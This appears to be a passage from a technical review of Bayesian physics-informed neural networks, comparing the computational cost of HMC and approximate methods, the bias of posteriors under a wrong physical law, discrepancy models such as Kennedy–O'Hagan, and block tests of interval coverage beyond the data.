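Imposing an equation through its residual does not by itself distort the posterior. *Bayesian Inference for PDE-based Inverse Problems* (2025) describes a test on an undamped oscillator with 20 noisy positions, all from the first half of the time span. The test used no neural network, and the unknowns were the squared frequency and the positions and velocities on a grid of times. HMC and a Laplace approximation both gave a posterior for the squared frequency that agreed closely with the exact one, including in width. The data from the first half of the span were enough to determine the squared frequency.

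The B-PINN posterior was also wide in *Evidential Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Scientific Discovery* (2025), which compared the intervals' coverage with their stated probability. B-PINNs sampled by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that includes HMC, tended to give intervals that were too wide, while those from deep ensembles were much too narrow. All the methods recovered the true constants to within one of their own standard deviations, but the B-PINN's estimates were the least accurate. A user who needs a safety margin may prefer the B-PINN's wide intervals to the ensemble's narrow ones, but the B-PINN is a poor way to measure a physical constant.

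Networks can also help without having a distribution on their weights. *Hierarchical Inference and Closure Learning via Adaptive Surrogates for ODEs and PDEs* (2026) uses them as fast substitutes for a numerical solver, while the posterior covers the physical parameters. The test measured coverage, which is how often the true parameters fell within two posterior standard deviations. The numerical solver and a network trained on its output were among the most reliable options, and a physics-informed neural network (PINN) was only slightly less accurate. A different network, trained on the equation alone, had coverage as low as 60%, so a poor substitute for the solver can make even a posterior over a handful of parameters unreliable.

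## Counting the cost against inference over a few physical parameters

Linka and colleagues call the B-PINN the most expensive of the six methods they tried on the COVID-19 data. They give no run times, but their settings allow a rough account of where the effort went. For any sampler that uses gradients, the cost of one useful draw is

$$\text{cost per effective draw}=\frac{N\,L\,c}{N_{\text{eff}}}.$$

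Here $N$ is the number of iterations, including the discarded early ones, $L$ is the number of gradients per iteration, and $c$ is the computation needed for one gradient. The effective sample size $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent draws that would estimate a posterior mean as well as the draws kept. It is usually smaller than the number kept, because successive draws are correlated. The formula leaves out the hours spent choosing the settings.

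### The COVID-19 models

| | Classical inference | B-PINN |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowns | 3 physical parameters, noise sd | 3 physical parameters, 1,153 weights and biases |
| Iterations | 2 chains of 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Draws kept | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| Gradients per iteration | chosen by the sampler, perhaps 7 | 50 |
| Total gradients | perhaps 84,000 | 300,000 |
| Work in each gradient | a formula at 225 days | a network at 225 days and its time derivatives at 365 |

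HMC needs one gradient per leapfrog step, and each gradient covers all the data and collocation points. The B-PINN run used 300,000 gradients, five times the 60,000 training steps of one plain PINN. Each B-PINN gradient takes roughly 4 million multiplications, while the oscillator's closed-form solution takes about 10,000. By this estimate, the whole B-PINN run needed over a thousand times as much arithmetic as the classical run, though a modern computer can handle either.

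Linka and colleagues count the unknowns differently. They allow a mean and a standard deviation for every parameter, which gives 6 unknowns for the classical model, 2,306 for the BNN and 2,312 for the B-PINN. MFVI would fit both, but HMC only draws values of the parameters. The means and standard deviations in the priors are not unknowns either, because the user fixes them in advance.

It is unclear how many effective draws the 300,000 gradients produced. The initial leapfrog step was 0.0005, so 50 steps make a path of length 0.025. If a weight's posterior sd is still 2, as in the prior, an independent draw requires a path of about 3.1. With the shorter path, about 25,600 draws of that weight equal one independent draw, and the run kept 3,000. The tuning phase may have lengthened the step, and predictions can converge sooner than individual weights. But if the step stayed near its initial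 value, the chain explored only a small part of the posterior. Paths of length 3.1 at that step size would have taken 38 million gradients.

The classical sampler sets its own step size and path length, so Linka and colleagues only had to choose a target acceptance rate. *Flow field tomography with uncertainty quantification using a Bayesian physics-informed neural network* (2021) describes HMC software in which the user must tune both settings carefully or switch to an adaptive version. *Bayesian Reasoning for Physics Informed Neural Networks* (2023) adds that HMC has no clear guideline for tuning hyperparameters such as the prior and noise scales. Each value the user tries can require another full run.

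### How the effort grows with dimension

Suppose the posterior consists of $d$ independent standard normals. A leapfrog path that takes a weight from $w$ to $w'$ changes its energy by $\Delta^2(w'^2-w^2)/8$. After a quarter swing this error has an sd of $\Delta^2/4$, and the errors of $d$ weights add up to an sd of $\Delta^2\sqrt d/4$. To keep the total at 1, which gives an acceptance probability of about 62%, the step must be

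$$\Delta=\frac{2}{d^{1/4}}.$$

Going from 4 unknowns to 1,156 therefore multiplies the number of steps by only 4.1. In a network, the computation for each gradient also grows roughly in proportion to $d$, so the computation per independent draw grows as $d^{5/4}$.

Real posteriors are harder to sample because they are much wider in some directions than in others. The leapfrog step must stay below twice the sd of the narrowest direction, or the simulated motion becomes unstable, while the path must be long enough for the widest. If the equation restricts one combination of weights to an sd of 0.001 and another keeps its prior sd of 2, a full path needs at least 1,570 steps. Making the narrowest direction ten times narrower multiplies that number by ten. A strictly enforced physical law can therefore make a B-PINN take much more computation to sample than a BNN of the same size.

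Rescaling the momentum to match the posterior's shape can remove much of this computation, but estimating that shape requires a matrix with one row per weight. Haußmann and colleagues consider HMC prohibitive for large problems because every path needs several gradients over the full data set.

### What the approximations cost

The table shows the main methods applied to the COVID-19 network with its three physical parameters. It assumes 60,000 training steps for each fitted network, one sampled network per step for MFVI, and 100 passes per prediction for MFVI and dropout.

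| Method | Training gradients | Numbers stored | Network passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 60,000 | 1,156 | 100 |
| MFVI | 60,000 | 2,312 | 100 |
| Linearised Laplace | 60,000, then one per data or collocation point | 670,000 | 1, plus a gradient |
| Ensemble of five | 300,000 | 5,780 | 5 |
| HMC | 300,000 | 3.5 million | 3,000 |

Five separately trained PINNs would have needed as many gradient evaluations as the HMC run, but a user can train them in parallel. The full Laplace covariance is manageable here, but its size grows with the square of the number of weights. For a network with a million weights, it would contain 500 billion distinct numbers, so users of large networks keep only part of it.

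Measured times show that prediction can take longer than training. *Bayesian Physics Informed Neural Networks for Reliable Transformer Prognostics* (2025) timed three networks on a laptop processor, with predictions at 466,560 points.

| Method | Training, seconds | Prediction, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PINN | 720 | 4 |
| Dropout PINN | 686 | 110 |
| B-PINN | 786 | 498 |

The B-PINN took only 9% longer to train than the plain PINN, but 134 times as long to predict. A finite-element solver, which divides the object into small pieces and solves the equation on them, needed no training and was the most efficient option for this problem.

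### Faster B-PINNs

Several recent methods save time by sampling fewer parameters. *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2025) first fits the whole network by variational inference, then runs HMC only on the parameters that contribute most to the predictive uncertainty. This cut the time per draw by a factor of 2 to 2.5 on two flow problems. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction of Lung Tumor Growth from Sparse Longitudinal CT Data* (2026) fits the network once, then samples only two growth constants and the initial tumour size. This is nearly classical inference, and its intervals leave out uncertainty about the weights.

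*E-PINNs* (2025) adds a small network to a trained PINN to represent epistemic uncertainty. It ran at 135 iterations a second on a regression test, compared with 22 for a B-PINN that needed 2,000 posterior draws for good calibration. Dropout was equally fast but gave worse uncertainty estimates. These speeds show the total time saved only if the methods need the same number of iterations.

For ordinary BNNs, *SCOPE Before You Sample* (2026) reports 3.5 to 7.5 times as many effective draws per second as its baseline on five regression problems. Coverage rose by 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points, and prediction regions were up to 18% larger.

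*Efficient Message Passing for Partial Differential Equation Priors* (Kazachkova, Hennicke and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that avoids sampling. For each measurement and collocation point, the algorithm calculates a normal distribution that summarises what the point implies about each weight. It multiplies these distributions together, which takes only additions if one stores each normal as a precision (one over the variance) and a precision-weighted mean. The algorithm makes repeated passes through all the points in random order, stopping when the weights' distributions no longer change or after 300 passes.

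They tested it on advection, in which a pattern moves at constant speed, and on the Fisher–KPP equation, in which a population grows and spreads. All the measurements were from time zero, so predictions for later times relied on the equation.

| | Message passing | HMC | MFVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error, advection | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.195 |
| Root mean square error, Fisher–KPP | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.727 |
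| CRPS, advection | 0.039 | 0.038 | 0.160 |
| CRPS, Fisher–KPP | 0.0038 | 0.0037 | 0.718 |

On advection, HMC took up to 6.6 times as long to train as message passing, and MFVI took up to 13 times as long. On Fisher–KPP, they took about 4 and 9 times as long. Message passing also made predictions up to 150 times faster than HMC, but its 90% intervals covered the exact solution less than 90% of the time, and less often than HMC's did. On Fisher–KPP, its predictive standard deviations were typically between 53% and 96% of HMC's.

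MFVI was the slowest method partly because of its settings. It ran for up to 30,000 steps with eight sampled networks per step, or as many as 240,000 gradients, and still did not converge on Fisher–KPP. After finding a starting point, HMC needed fewer than 55,000 gradients because Kazachkova and colleagues rescaled the momentum and used about ten leapfrog steps per draw. Every HMC run gave more than 100 effective draws for each weight.

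The networks had a single nonlinear unit fed by fixed sines and cosines. With three or four units, message passing became less accurate on the faster-moving patterns. The speed advantage has therefore not yet been shown for networks of the size used for the COVID-19 data.

### Sampling the physical parameters is faster and covers better

Obermayr and Peharz (2026), in *Uncovering and Fixing Collider Bias in Bayesian PINNs*, compared a B-PINN with inference over a few physical parameters when random disturbances affect the motion. The classical likelihood has no simple formula in this case, so for each proposed set of parameters, their particle method simulates 1,000 to 2,000 possible motions and estimates the likelihood from how well they match the data. This was still up to 13 times faster than HMC on a B-PINN with about 1,400 weights. In a separate benchmark, the particle method took 0.5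 to 6.7 seconds per effective draw.

On ten simulated data sets from a damped oscillator, the particle method's 90% intervals for the damping ratio (damping divided by mass) always contained the true value. The B-PINN's intervals contained it for only four of the data sets, although its posterior was wider and its chains had converged. All ten of the B-PINN's posterior means were too low.

The error arises because a B-PINN's prior treats the network weights and the physical parameters as independent, and the residual likelihood then favours parameter values that allow more curves with small residuals. Weaker damping allows more such curves. For this oscillator, with mass $m$, damping $c$ and a record of length $\mathcal T$, adding $c\mathcal T/2m$ to the log posterior removed 97.5% of the bias with almost no extra computation. More complicated equations may have no correction that requires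 so little computation.

The bias accounts for little of the disagreement on the COVID-19 data. With $m=1$ and $\mathcal T$ equal to one year, the same correction would raise the B-PINN's damping by about 0.08, a fifth of its posterior standard deviation.

Obermayr and Peharz gave both methods the true size of the disturbances. When they assumed disturbances in data that had none, even the exactly computed classical intervals missed the true damping ratio in all ten data sets. Their particle method also becomes impractical for finely discretized partial differential equations, where each simulation has many more variables.

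### When each likelihood needs a costly simulation

Classical inference takes little computation for the oscillator because the solution is a formula. For a loaded steel plate, each new stiffness value may require a finite-element simulation, and a sampler may need tens of thousands of simulations.

In *Deterministic and statistical calibration of constitutive models from full-field data*, Anton, Tröger and colleagues (2024) trained a network to replace the simulator. The network took a position on the plate and two material parameters, the bulk modulus (resistance to compression) and the shear modulus (resistance to change of shape), and returned the displacements at that position. They trained it on the equations at 1,024 combinations of the two moduli, and used finite-element results for 128 combinations to speed up training. They then fixed the weights and sampled only the two moduli.

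Training on an A100 graphics processor took 14 hours for a linear elastic plate and 45 hours for a rubber-like one. After that, computing each posterior took less than a minute and 30,000 network evaluations. To test coverage, Anton and colleagues simulated 100 noisy data sets for each material.

| Material | Coverage, bulk modulus | Coverage, shear modulus |
|---|---|---|
| Linear elastic | 94% | 92% |
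| Rubber-like | 93% | 98% |

With 100 data sets, the measured coverage of an interval whose true coverage is 95% has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, so all four results are consistent with 95%. The test used the correct law and noise level, and moduli within the network's training range. It checked intervals for the parameters, not for predictions at new inputs. Anton and colleagues warn that the network extrapolates poorly, so the prior should give little weight to moduli outside that range.

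In a real tensile test, the network gave nearly the same posterior as the finite-element model. Sampling with the network was about 300 times faster when both ran on a single processor thread.

Later work shows the same saving in computing time and a risk to coverage. *Fragment size density estimator for shrinkage-induced fracture* (2025) reports that sampling took two hours with a PINN that took at most six hours to train, compared with an estimated 5,000 hours for an equally accurate conventional solver. *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* (2026) uses a network that maps whole input functions to solutions. The network's intervals covered 84.2% of test values with ordinary training and 94.7% when the likelihood allowed for the network's errors. The second version's intervals were about 50% wider, but it took 25% less time to build because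 it needed less simulation data.

### Break-even

Let $T$ be the training time, $m$ the number of simulations used in training, $t_s$ the time per simulation and $t_n$ the time per network evaluation. Training a network saves time after

$$N^*=\frac{T+m\,t_s}{t_s-t_n}$$

likelihood evaluations. For the tensile test, training took 32 hours and used 128 simulated parameter combinations, and each network evaluation took at most 0.002 seconds. The last column assumes 30,000 evaluations per posterior.

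| Time per simulation | Evaluations to break even | Posteriors to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 seconds | 14 million | 480 |
| 0.1 seconds | 1.2 million | 39 |
| 1 second | 116,000 | 3.9 |
| 10 seconds | 11,700 | 0.4 |
| 1 minute | 2,000 | 0.07 |

Using the network saves time overall when computing even a single posterior if each simulation takes more than about 3.9 seconds. It would never save time for the COVID-19 oscillator, because the oscillator's formula is faster to evaluate than a network.

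These figures apply only if simulations run one after another. Anton and colleagues use a sampler that moves 100 chains together and can update 50 at a time. With 50 processors, the threshold for a single posterior rises from 3.9 seconds to over three minutes.

The break-even point rises further if the posterior can be computed faster. Anton and colleagues found the best-fitting moduli with only tens of evaluations, and the posteriors were close to normal, so a Laplace approximation would have worked about as well as 30,000 draws. If the approximation takes 20 one-second simulations, the network saves time only after about 5,800 posteriors. Someone monitoring a bridge around the clock might need that many, but a laboratory testing one steel specimen would do better to run the simulator.

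## Allowing for a physical law that is wrong

Sampling a few physical parameters takes little computation and usually gives a narrow posterior. If the law is wrong, the posterior is still narrow, and more data make it narrower without making it more accurate. The classical posterior for the COVID-19 waves, which gave their period to within a quarter of a day, was probably an example. A model can allow for the law's errors with an extra term, but the user must then decide how that term behaves where there are no measurements.

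### A posterior that settles on the wrong value

Take a machine that turns effort $x$ into work $y$. Without losses it would produce $y=\beta x$, where the efficiency $\beta$ is 0.65. Friction takes a growing share as the effort rises, so the real output is

$$\zeta(x)=\frac{0.65\,x}{1+0.05\,x}.$$

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, used a "simple machine" to study how well physical constants can be learned from an imperfect model. Even though the model is wrong, the machine's efficiency is well defined as the slope of the real curve of work against effort at zero effort ($x=0$), where the losses vanish.

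Suppose a user ignores the losses and fits the straight line. With a flat prior and noise sd $\sigma$, the posterior for $\beta$ is normal, with

$$\hat\beta=\frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2},\qquad \mathrm{sd}(\beta)=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum x_i^2}}.$$

The sum in the second formula grows in proportion to the number of measurements $n$, so the sd shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The estimate approaches the slope that best fits the curve over the measured range, and that slope is not 0.65. The error therefore stays about the same, and the ratio of error to sd grows as $\sqrt n$. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) gives the posteriors for two ranges of effort.

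| Measurements | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Error in sds | Effort 2 to 6 | Error in sds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | $0.562\pm0.029$ | 3.0 | $0.533\pm0.023$ | 5.1 |
| 31 | $0.570\pm0.017$ | 4.7 | $0.529\pm0.011$ | 11 |
| 91 | $0.571\pm0.012$ | 6.6 | $0.528\pm0.007$ | 17 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | – | 0.529 | – |

The estimates from the two ranges also differ by about three standard deviations with 91 measurements. If the law were right, both would approach 0.65. Refitting on separate ranges is an easy way to check a law, but it needs enough data to show a difference.

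Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart proved a general version of this result in 2012. The posterior approaches a normal distribution around the parameter value $\theta^*$ that brings the model's distribution of the data closest to the real one, in KL divergence. With normal noise of known sd, $\theta^*$ minimises the mean squared difference between the law's predictions and the true values over the measured inputs. The theorem needs independent observations from one source and a fixed number of parameters. It also needs a single best value where the prior has positive density and the log-likelihood is smooth and curved. If two values fit equally well, the posterior may never concentrate around either. A credible interval for $\theta^*$ can still have the wrong width, because it depends on the assumed noise and not on how much the estimate varies between data sets.

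Predictions go wrong in the same way. In another of O'Hagan's examples, an object heats up in a hot medium and later cools along with it. The user fits $\theta_1te^{-\theta_2t}$, but the real curve is $10t(1+t^2/10)^{-1.5}$. With 91 measurements, all from the first unit of time, the predicted peak was at time $5.00\pm0.47$ and temperature $19.4\pm1.6$. The real peak is at time 2.24 and temperature 12.2, so the errors are 5.9 and 4.7 standard deviations. Measurements up to $t=4$, well past the peak, brought both errors down to about 0.3, but they moved the estimate of the initial heating rate from 10.6 to 12.8, further from its true value of 10.

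### The discrepancy function

Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, added the missing term in 2001, with a release of radiation at Tomsk as one of their examples. In its basic form, their model of an observation is

$$y_i=\eta(x_i,\theta)+\delta(x_i)+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the physical model, $\delta$ the discrepancy and $\varepsilon_i$ the noise. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) sets out the usual prior for $\delta$, a GP with mean zero and a stationary kernel. Stationary means that the prior correlation depends only on the distance between two inputs, so the prior sd $\tau$ is the same everywhere.

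The data determine only the sum of $\eta$ and $\delta$. For the simple machine, an efficiency of 0.65 with a discrepancy of $-0.65x^2/(20+x)$ gives exactly the real curve. An efficiency of 0.55 gives the same curve if the discrepancy is $0.1x$ higher. Both would fit unlimited noise-free measurements equally well, so the choice between them would depend on which discrepancy the prior makes more plausible.

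Within the data this hardly matters for prediction, because the sum is right either way. Outside, the two parts behave differently. For a given $\theta$, the predicted mean at a new input $x_*$ is

$$\eta(x_*,\theta)+\mathbf k_*^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\big(\mathbf y-\boldsymbol\eta(\theta)\big),$$

where $\mathbf k_*$ and $K$ now hold the prior covariances of the discrepancy. With an RBF kernel, the correction fades within a few length scales of the data, leaving the physical law with whatever $\theta$ the fit chose, and the sd of the discrepancy returns to $\tau$.

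A constant $\tau$ describes the machine's losses poorly because they grow with $x$. At the true efficiency, they are 0.43 at $x=4$, 0.9 at $x=6$ and 6.5 at $x=20$. A user who saw only the loss at $x=4$ might choose $\tau=0.4$, which allows for errors of about $\pm0.8$ at any distance.

Newer versions of the method have the same limit. *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (2026) builds the GP into the physical model instead of adding it to the output, and constrains the GP to overlap less with the parameters. The resulting model's extrapolations still return to the prior predictive distribution. Wilkinson, in *Uncertainty quantification*, uses the simple machine to argue that adding a GP is appealing but flawed.

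### Vague and informative priors for the machine

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan compared a vague discrepancy prior, a zero-mean GP, with an informative one. For the informative prior, they conditioned the GP on four facts about the losses: the discrepancy and its slope are both zero at $x=0$, and the slope is negative at $x=0.5$ and $x=1.5$. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) lists the resulting estimates for measurements between 0.2 and 4 with a noise sd of 0.01. The row without a discrepancy gives the best-fitting slope.

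| Discrepancy prior | Efficiency, 31 measurements | Efficiency, 61 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Vague | 0.535 | 0.533 |
| Informative | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| True value | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The vague prior moved the estimate further from the truth than ignoring the losses did, but it also made the posterior much broader. O'Hagan reports that more data no longer made matters worse, although the posterior still missed the true value of 0.65. Without a discrepancy term, 31 measurements with this little noise would give a posterior standard deviation of about 0.0008, while the estimate would be off by 0.08.

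With the vague prior, predictions at $x=1.5$, inside the data, were good and improved with more measurements. At $x=6$, more measurements did not help, because they were all taken at $x<4$. O'Hagan calls the prediction there acceptable but warns that it gets worse further out, and that the intervals may be too narrow even though they are wide.

The informative prior came within 0.012 of the true efficiency because its four facts are true and the data could not have supplied them. Nuclear TALENT's *Introduction to discrepancy models*, written for a nuclear physics course, notes that users can rarely specify such knowledge accurately. O'Hagan adds that extrapolation also requires good knowledge of the discrepancy beyond the data. The conditions at 0, 0.5 and 1.5 do not provide that knowledge.

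Suppose the user goes further and assumes that the losses are proportional to $x^2$ everywhere. This satisfies all four conditions. With unlimited data between 0 and 4, the fit is $0.642x-0.0254x^2$. The table compares this fit with two straight lines, one with the best-fitting slope and one with the true efficiency.

| Effort | Real output | Best-fitting line | Line with true efficiency | Line minus squared loss |
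|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.26 | 2.60 | 2.16 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.40 | 3.90 | 2.94 |
| 20 | 6.50 | 11.3 | 13.0 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 7.80 | 17.0 | 19.5 | $-3.6$ |

The squared loss predicts very well at $x=6$, but by $x=30$ it predicts negative work and is further from the truth than the best-fitting line. The line with the true efficiency is worse than the best-fitting line at every effort in the table. A GP whose correction fades to zero would eventually return to one of these lines. Its predictions far from the data would therefore be worse with the informative prior than with the vague one, because the informative prior keeps the efficiency closer to the truth.

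### Identifying the parameter by assumption

Li and Xiong's 2022 method removes the ambiguity by fixing the average discrepancy over a chosen range of inputs, by default at zero. With that default, the parameter is the value at which the law and reality have the same average over the range. For the simple machine, this gives 0.574 over the whole range and 0.628 over efforts below 1, where the losses are small. To get exactly 0.65, the user would have to know that the discrepancy integrates to $-0.6035$. The constraint makes the parameter identifiable, meaning that only one value is compatible with unlimited data, but that value is the physical one only if the constraint is true.

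A Bayesian extension followed. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (a different Li, with the same co-author), write the difference between reality and the model run at any setting $\theta$ as

$$\delta(x,\theta)=\alpha(x)+\beta(x)^\top(\theta-\theta^p)+\lVert\theta-\theta^p\rVert^2\,\omega(x,\theta),$$

where $\theta^p$ is the true physical value. The function $\alpha$ is the error that remains at $\theta^p$. The other two terms describe the effect of running the model at the wrong setting. All three functions have GP priors, and a Markov chain sampler draws them together with $\theta^p$. A prediction adds $\alpha$ to the physical model at $\theta^p$.

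The method uses as many regions as there are parameters. It assumes that $\alpha$ has a known average over each region, again zero by default, that $\omega$ averages zero over each region, and that the regional averages of $\beta$ are enough to tell the parameters apart. Li and Xiong prove that $\theta^p$ is identifiable under these assumptions. Because reality does not change with the setting $\theta$, the assumptions also require the physical model's average output over each region to be linear in $\theta$, which a user can check before collecting data.

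In simulations the method was far more accurate than its competitors. With 11 measurements and one parameter whose true value was 2.5, its mean squared error was 0.0001, compared with 0.24 for the Kennedy–O'Hagan model. In one test, its 90% intervals for the parameter kept covering the true value, while those from an earlier version without the $\omega$ term increasingly missed it.

These simulations are weaker evidence than they look. In every one, the true value lies exactly in the middle of the range that the prior allows, so a method that ignored the data and returned the midpoint would have had no error. In all but one, the nonlinear part of the physical model is also centred on the true value, so the value can be read from the model's formula alone. One test of the constraint suggests that this affected the results. With the average of $\alpha$ wrongly fixed at zero, matching the averages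 gives a parameter of 1.82. The method's estimates still stayed within about 0.013 of the true value, 2, so something other than the constraint must have kept them there.

### Mirrors above 400 degrees

The industrial test does not have this weakness, because nobody knows the true parameters. It concerns mirrors for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which manufacturers use to print computer chips. Heating damages the mirrors' thin layers and lowers their reflectance. The physical model has two unknowns: how strongly a barrier layer blocks diffusion and how sensitive diffusion is to temperature. It leaves out several known effects, including growing roughness and sudden structural changes.

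Li and Xiong had 100 measurements from a Chinese lithography company, taken at temperatures between 250 and 500. The published data were modified for confidentiality. Li and Xiong fitted each method to the measurements taken at temperatures up to 400 and predicted the rest.

| Method | Root mean square error | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy–O'Hagan | 0.030 | 97.5% |
| Orthogonal GP | 0.023 | 60% |
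| Projected calibration | 0.113 | 0% |
| Li and Xiong, without $\omega$ | 0.028 | 100% |
| Li and Xiong, full method | 0.011 | 100% |

*Bayesian calibration of inexact computer models* (Plumlee, 2017) proposed the orthogonal GP, which keeps the discrepancy from imitating a change in the parameters. Projected calibration defines the parameters as those that fit best. Both methods gave narrow posteriors for the parameters and failed on coverage, as expected from the theory of misspecified posteriors.

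The full method was by far the most accurate, but its intervals were probably too wide. The coverage figures suggest there were 40 test points. If each had an independent 90% chance of being covered, all 40 would be covered only 1.5% of the time. This is a rough check, because the errors are unlikely to be independent and the paper gives no interval widths. The Kennedy–O'Hagan intervals also covered nearly every point, but that method's predictions were much less accurate.

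Li and Xiong conclude that reliable extrapolation depends mainly on recovering the physical parameters. The simple machine is a counterexample, because its true efficiency gives worse predictions than the best-fitting value. Their conclusion holds if the discrepancy stays small outside the data. In their one-parameter simulation, the discrepancy was a bounded wave around a straight trend, so the right slope kept the prediction close. For the mirrors, $\alpha$ fades towards a prior mean near zero at high temperatures, so the prediction there relies on the idealised law being nearly right, which it evidently was up to 500. The identifiability theorem does not strictly apply to the mirrors, because the physical model's average reflectance is not linear in its parameters.

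### Networks as the discrepancy

A neural network can take the place of the GP. In 2023 Zongren Zou, Xuhui Meng and George Karniadakis put one inside the equation of a PINN. For the spring, the equation becomes

$$u''+k\,u=s(x;v),$$

where $s$ is a second network with weights $v$. They tested the idea on flows of fluids whose viscosity the assumed law described wrongly, and used B-PINNs and ensembles for the uncertainty. Where there are measurements, $s$ can learn the missing physics.

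Beyond the measurements, collocation points restrict $u$ only through the prior on $s$, because any curve satisfies the corrected equation if $s$ equals its $u''+ku$. The user has to choose both how large $s$ may be and over what distance it persists. Suppose $s$ has a prior sd of 1 beyond $x=1$. If it takes an independent value on each stretch of length 0.1, the sd of the prediction at $x=3$ is 0.35, the same as with one collocation point per stretch and a residual sd of 1. If it keeps a single value from $x=1$ to $x=3$, the sd is $1-\cos2=1.42$. When $s$ is a neural network, the choice of activation function is therefore also an assumption about the physics. A tanh network behaves more like the second case once its units saturate, while a ReLU network lets the missing force grow with distance.

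Myers, Starkman and Necib (2026), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Modeling Galactic Gravitational Potentials*, add a network to an analytic law for the Milky Way's gravity. Their potential is

$$\phi(\mathbf x)=\phi_{\text{analytic}}(\mathbf x;a)+\frac{g(\mathbf x;w)}{n(\mathbf x)},$$

where $g$ is the network and the scaling function $n$ takes out the main trend with distance from the centre, so that the correction fades in the way gravity does. They trained it on simulated accelerations at 4,096 positions, with the Large Magellanic Cloud, a satellite galaxy, missing from the analytic part. To keep the network from taking over what the law could explain, they first gave its weights a prior sd of 0.01 and later relaxed this to 1.

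An orbit computed in the reconstructed field stayed within 1.0 kiloparsec of the true one for a billion years, compared with 20.6 kiloparsecs for an analytic model that included the satellite. The comparison favors the network, because Myers and colleagues deliberately gave the analytic model a wrong position and size for the satellite instead of fitting them. When they fitted the analytic form to the network's reconstruction, they recovered the satellite's mass, size and distance to within 1.5%.

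A time-dependent version kept its errors below 1% over a wide range of distances and times, including some outside the training data, though it was more accurate inside. Myers and colleagues do not report interval coverage outside the training data. The posterior is an MFVI approximation that uses the training loss in place of a likelihood. As printed, that loss is an average over the data, so doubling the number of measurements would not narrow the interval. The fading correction is better justified than most discrepancy priors, since the pull of any limited amount of mass weakens with distance. The correction would fail if a second satellite lay outside the sampled region.

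### A rigid law or a flexible correction

One reply is that a nearly right law may predict better on its own than with a flexible correction. Plumlee accepts that a model can be useful even if no parameter values make it match reality everywhere. His example is a ball falling from eight metres, with a law that ignores air resistance. In their 2022 paper, Li and Xiong use the same ball, set gravity to 10 metres per second squared, and find that a value of 7.41 best fits the first second of the fall. After 1.5 seconds the ball has fallen 7.9 metres, while the law predicts 9.8 metres with the fitted value and 12.8 with the true one. The fitted value is physically wrong, but it predicts better because it partly compensates for the missing air resistance.

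The reply is often right about the central prediction. The squared loss in the machine example beats the best-fitting line only up to an effort of about 25, and far from the data a stationary GP only widens the law's interval. The reply does not help with intervals, though. The discrepancy would need a standard deviation of about 0.2 at $x=6$ and 2.5 at $x=20$ for the best-fitting line's 95% interval to reach the truth, although the line is never wrong by more than 0.1 for $x$ between 0 and 4.

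The prediction can stay centred on the law while the discrepancy's prior sd grows with distance from the training data, at a rate set by knowledge of the machine rather than by the residuals. For example, friction cannot create work or make the output negative, so someone who knew the efficiency from the design could say that the output at $x=20$ lies between 0 and 13. That range is too wide for most purposes, but it contains the real output of 6.5, and the same argument holds at any effort.

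## Testing the intervals beyond the data and correcting them

Measurements at efforts below 4 can test the method on a shorter extrapolation, but they cannot confirm an interval for the simple machine at an effort of 20. The user sets aside the measurements between 3 and 4, fits everything to the rest, and counts how many of the withheld values fall inside their intervals.

### Withholding whole blocks

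The withheld measurements should form a block, as in the 2019 gap tests by Foong and colleagues, but a test of extrapolation needs the block at the edge of the range. In a time series, the block should come after all the training data. With the COVID-19 counts, one could fit days 1 to 150 and predict the next 30, then fit days 1 to 180 and predict the next 30, and so on. This gives seven tests over the year, all with the same forecast length.

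Every setting, including the prior scale, the noise sd and any temperature or physics weight, has to come from the remaining data. The physics weight recommended for the plain PINN on the COVID-19 data did not meet this requirement.

The user should report coverage separately for each distance from the training data. If there are several inputs, one can rescale each input and take the distance to the nearest training point, or use Fiedler and Lucia's affine cost. The user should choose the measure before looking at the results, because at least one measure will usually make the intervals look good.

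Passing a block test supports the interval only about as far out as the withheld block reaches. Suppose we withhold the four outermost sine measurements and fit the straight line to the seven between $-0.6$ and 0.6. At $x=1$ the line predicts 0.954, where the sine is 0.841. The sd for a new observation there is 0.143, so the error is only 0.8 sds and the line passes, but it still fails completely at $x=3$. With more precise data, where each value was the average of a hundred readings, the error at $x=1$ would be about eight sds and the line would fail the test.

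### What random splits hide

Most published tests instead pick the test points at random from the whole data set. An example from nuclear physics shows how much this can understate a model's error on new data. Theories of the atomic nucleus predict its binding energy, and hence its mass, with errors that follow patterns, so physicists train a model on the differences between theory and measurement and use it to correct the theory. *Further exploration of the machine-learning-based nuclear mass table* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with decision trees for four theories. The table compares the typical error (root mean square, in millions of electronvolts, MeV) on a random fifth of 2,408 known nuclei with the error on 23 nuclei first measured after 2022.

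| Corrected theory | Random split | New nuclei |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid drop | 0.234 | 0.570 |
| Duflo–Zuker | 0.213 | 0.558 |
| Weizsäcker–Skyrme | 0.170 | 0.581 |
| Finite-range droplet | 0.222 | 0.512 |

The errors on the new nuclei are 2.3 to 3.4 times as large as those on the random split. The theory that ranked first on the random split ranked last on the new nuclei, although 23 cases are too few to draw firm conclusions from differences this small. An interval with the right width for the random split would be far too narrow for the new measurements.

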